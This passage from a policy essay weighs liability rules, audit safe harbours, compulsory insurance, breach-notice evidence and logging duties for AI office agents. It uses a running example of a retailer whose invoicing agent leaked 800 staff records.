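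The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit a developer's liability for such harm. In the earlier example of a $400,000 leak for which the developer was 40% responsible, the retailer could try to recover $160,000 instead of $18,000.

In August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* listed the bill as introduced, with no roll-call vote. The bill lapses when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Durbin is retiring.

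Several newer proposals cover less of the problem. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The retailer's staff are such third parties, so the bill might help them, depending on which losses it covers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the October text as draft legislation.

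Hawley has also worked with Senator Chris Murphy on a bill about hacking by agents, which would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill, but Roll Call reported that morning that they had not yet done so. The bill would not apply to the retailer, because its agent did not hack anyone. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that another bill, the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), does not divide losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent acts without authorisation.

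The Future of Life Institute (2026) has published a model bill that would make AI developers strictly liable, but only for catastrophic harm. The institute argues that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that can barely test the AI model, let alone fix it. This complaint also applies to ordinary leaks.

Opponents mostly cite competition, and Republican senators at the September hearing stressed the need to keep pace with China. Covering losses from leaked payroll files would presumably cost American developers very little compared with their spending on computing, so this objection is stronger against open-ended liability for disasters.

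### The EU directive that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission proposed its AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have kept the requirement of fault but made it easier to link that fault to the harm. If a claimant showed that the defendant had breached a duty of care, that the breach had probably influenced the AI's output, and that the output had caused the damage, the court would have presumed a causal link between the breach and the output, which the defendant could rebut. For AI outside the high-risk list, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

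In February 2025 the European Commission said it foresaw no agreement on its proposed AI Liability Directive, and it formally withdrew the proposal that October. Supporters of withdrawal thought the new product liability directive covered enough. That is hard to accept for leaks, since the product directive excludes privacy infringements and pure economic loss. But the withdrawn text would have filled this gap poorly. The retailer's German staff could have used its presumption against the model's developer only after proving that the developer had been careless, which is the hardest part of their case. Nor could a court have used the withdrawn text to order the developer to disclose its tests, because an invoicing agent is not high-risk. In a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, Andrea Bertolini (2025) preferred strict liability for high-risk systems, which would not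 apply to the retailer either.

### Safe harbours for audited firms

Several states already protect businesses that follow a recognised security programme, and some reformers want similar protection for firms whose AI passes an outside audit. As first drafted, California's SB 813 of 2025 would have given certified developers a defence to claims for personal injury and property damage, but the bill stalled in the legislature. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield developers of AI products used by doctors, lawyers and other professionals if they publish documentation of how the product works and where it fails.

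Small businesses gain most from this approach because a checklist is easier to follow than a vague standard like "reasonable security." An auditor who insisted on separate folders for invoices would probably have prevented the retailer's leak. Without separate folders, the retailer would have failed the audit and had no protection.

The usual objections are that the audited firm pays the auditor and that a certificate covers only one version of the agent on one day. Developers replace models every few months, and a new one may handle the same folder differently. The law could require a new test after each model change, but few small firms could afford one large enough to catch rare leaks. A certificate that gave a full defence would also shift losses to the victims. If the retailer had passed an honest audit and its agent had still sent the staff records, 800 people would have had to bear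 the loss, though they gained nothing from the agent. Protecting firms only from punitive damages, as Connecticut does, seems fairer.

### Compulsory insurance

The European Parliament's 2020 plan would also have required operators of high-risk AI to carry insurance, as drivers do. Insurance pays victims when the deployer can't, and it lets a small firm pay a regular premium instead of risking a large, unpredictable loss. If 5,000 businesses each have a one in 500 chance per year of a leak costing $400,000, together they can expect ten leaks a year. Those leaks would cost $4 million in total, or $800 per business before the insurer's own costs.

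The weakness of compulsory insurance is that the insured businesses may all use the same model. If a faulty update raised the chance of a leak to one in 20 for a year, 5,000 businesses would have about 250 leaks, costing $100 million in total. Insurers have been adding AI exclusions to their policies, and if nobody sells cover on reasonable terms, requiring it amounts to a ban. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), also doubt that insurers do much to make their customers safer. Advocates can point to government backing for the worst years, which some countries already provide for terrorism insurance, though taxpayers would then help pay for the developers' mistakes.

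If insurance were compulsory, the retailer's insurer would pay most of the $400,000, but the staff would still need a valid claim. An insurer might also have refused to cover an invoicing agent that could open every folder, which would have helped the staff more than the policy.

### Evidence on whether notice works

Proposals to widen notification duties depend on notices doing some good. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, 2011) compares changes in identity-theft complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 between states that had a notification law and states that had not yet adopted one. It estimates that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. Complaints are an imperfect measure because most victims never complain, and a notice may prompt some of them to do so, which would hide part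 of the benefit.

Later studies are less encouraging. *More Than a Suspect* (2020), by Fabio Bisogni and Hadi Asghari, used data from 2005 to 2017 and found that the laws slightly reduced identity theft. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023), by Brad Greenwood and Paul Vaaler, compared states before and after they adopted the laws and found no fall in the number or size of breaches, and no later fall in misuse of the data. Its estimates were precise enough to make a large effect unlikely. Aniket Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2023) may partly reconcile these results, because it found that the effect depended on what else a state's law contained and that a basic duty to notify did little by itself.

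All of these studies combine accidental disclosures with thefts, but people who receive misdirected email are rarely criminals. The benefit of notifying people after an agent's mistake is therefore probably smaller than 6%.

People respond to notices addressed to them. In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind* (2015), Vyacheslav Mikhed and Michael Vogan studied the 2012 theft of tax records in South Carolina. A large share of the victims signed up for fraud protection, while people who had only seen the news did almost nothing. In a RAND survey by Lillian Ablon and colleagues (2016), 62% of people offered free credit monitoring after a breach accepted it. But 44% of those notified had already heard of the breach, and only 11% stopped dealing with the company. An office agent's email will seldom make the news, so a letter may be the only way for staff to learn of it.

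Even accurate notices have costs. Suppose a notice costs $10 in postage, staff time and the reader's time, and prevents $100 of loss if somebody misuses the data. It is worth sending only if the chance of misuse is above one in ten. If it prevents $1,000 of loss, as it might for a social security number, the threshold falls to one in 100. This calculation leaves out the harm that needless notices do by making people less likely to heed later ones. Yixin Zou and colleagues (2019) examined 161 breach notices and found most of them hard to read and many vague about whether the reader was affected.

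California's breach notification law has no harm threshold, which is hard to defend when a known recipient has deleted a misdirected email. The retailer's notice to its 800 staff is easier to justify, because nobody yet knows who opened the folder.

### Notice about other secrets and known faults

A duty to report leaked business secrets would require only one message to one company, which avoids most of the fatigue problem. It would also fit trade secret law, under which promptly warning the recipient helps preserve protection. Businesses would object that they already settle this by contract, and that a company can't easily tell which of its files contain somebody's trade secret. A statute could address the second objection by covering only access keys, which their issuer can cancel, and information that is marked confidential or received under a promise of confidence. The retailer would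 then have a fixed time to tell its supplier about the leaked price list and to notify any outside company that issued a leaked key. Small suppliers with no written agreement would benefit most.

Another proposal would make developers and tool vendors tell deployers about known faults that cause leaks. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already requires manufacturers to inform affected users about severe security incidents and exploited vulnerabilities, but this does not cover a fault such as a model's tendency to attach whole folders.

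A duty to report "faults" would need a measurable trigger, because developers would object that every model leaks sometimes and the duty has no natural limit. One workable trigger would be a new version that disobeys instructions about confidential files noticeably more often than the last. Gardhouse and colleagues give a more serious reason for caution, arguing that duties based on disclosure by providers do not adequately address responsibility spread across many companies. A warning helps only if the deployer reads it and has a setting to change.

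The Vermont Legislature's *H.792* (2026) defines an adequate warning as one a prudent person would have given a consumer, so the definition is of little use to a retailer.

If the developer had been required to report poor test results, the retailer would have either closed the staff folder or lost its excuse for leaving it open.

### Logs and exceptions for software

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require companies to report certain incidents to the US Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records such as telemetry, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The bill targets dangerous systems, but with office agents, too, one party can hold evidence that another needs. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, and a legislature could extend that rule to any agent with access to other people's data.

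A full log is a hazard because it holds a second copy of everything the agent read. It would be safer to keep the file names, recipients, times and permissions for a year and the contents for a few weeks. Blycha and colleagues want to go further and register each agent to a legal person. They argue that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act but not who is responsible for it. For the retailer, a duty to share logs would establish which files left the company and whether anybody had used the access keys. The duty would have to cover recipients too to establish whether the agency had opened the folder, and recruitment agencies would reasonably object to keeping records of other people's mistakes.

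The simplest reform is to add a sentence to each notification statute stating whether exceptions for a "person", "employee" or "agent" cover software. If they did, a hospital would not need to do a risk assessment each time its AI agent opened the wrong chart and discarded it. To prevent abuse, a legislature could cover software only while it works on a task within the access of the employee who assigned it. The amendment would change nothing for the retailer in California or Germany, because its agent sent the files outside the business. In New York, the retailer could avoid giving notice of a similar email only if it also found that misuse was unlikely.

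### The new Congress

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver safeguards. Bills that make it easier to sue developers should at least get hearings, and Hawley, a Republican, supports them.

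These proposals may be hard to pass. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) expects the party to fracture, because its winning candidates are very different from one another and have little consensus on AI. Hashim's early count gave the Democrats perhaps 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. That is short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds in each house needed to override a veto by President Trump, who has urged restraint on regulation. The outgoing Congress has also been slow to act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

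A broad federal override of state AI laws is probably less likely to pass than before unless it comes with new duties for developers. A Senate draft described by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, combined an override with a duty of care for AI companies. Depending on its wording, such an override could remove California's bar on the autonomy defence. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the election could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Changes to breach notification will therefore most likely come piecemeal from the states.
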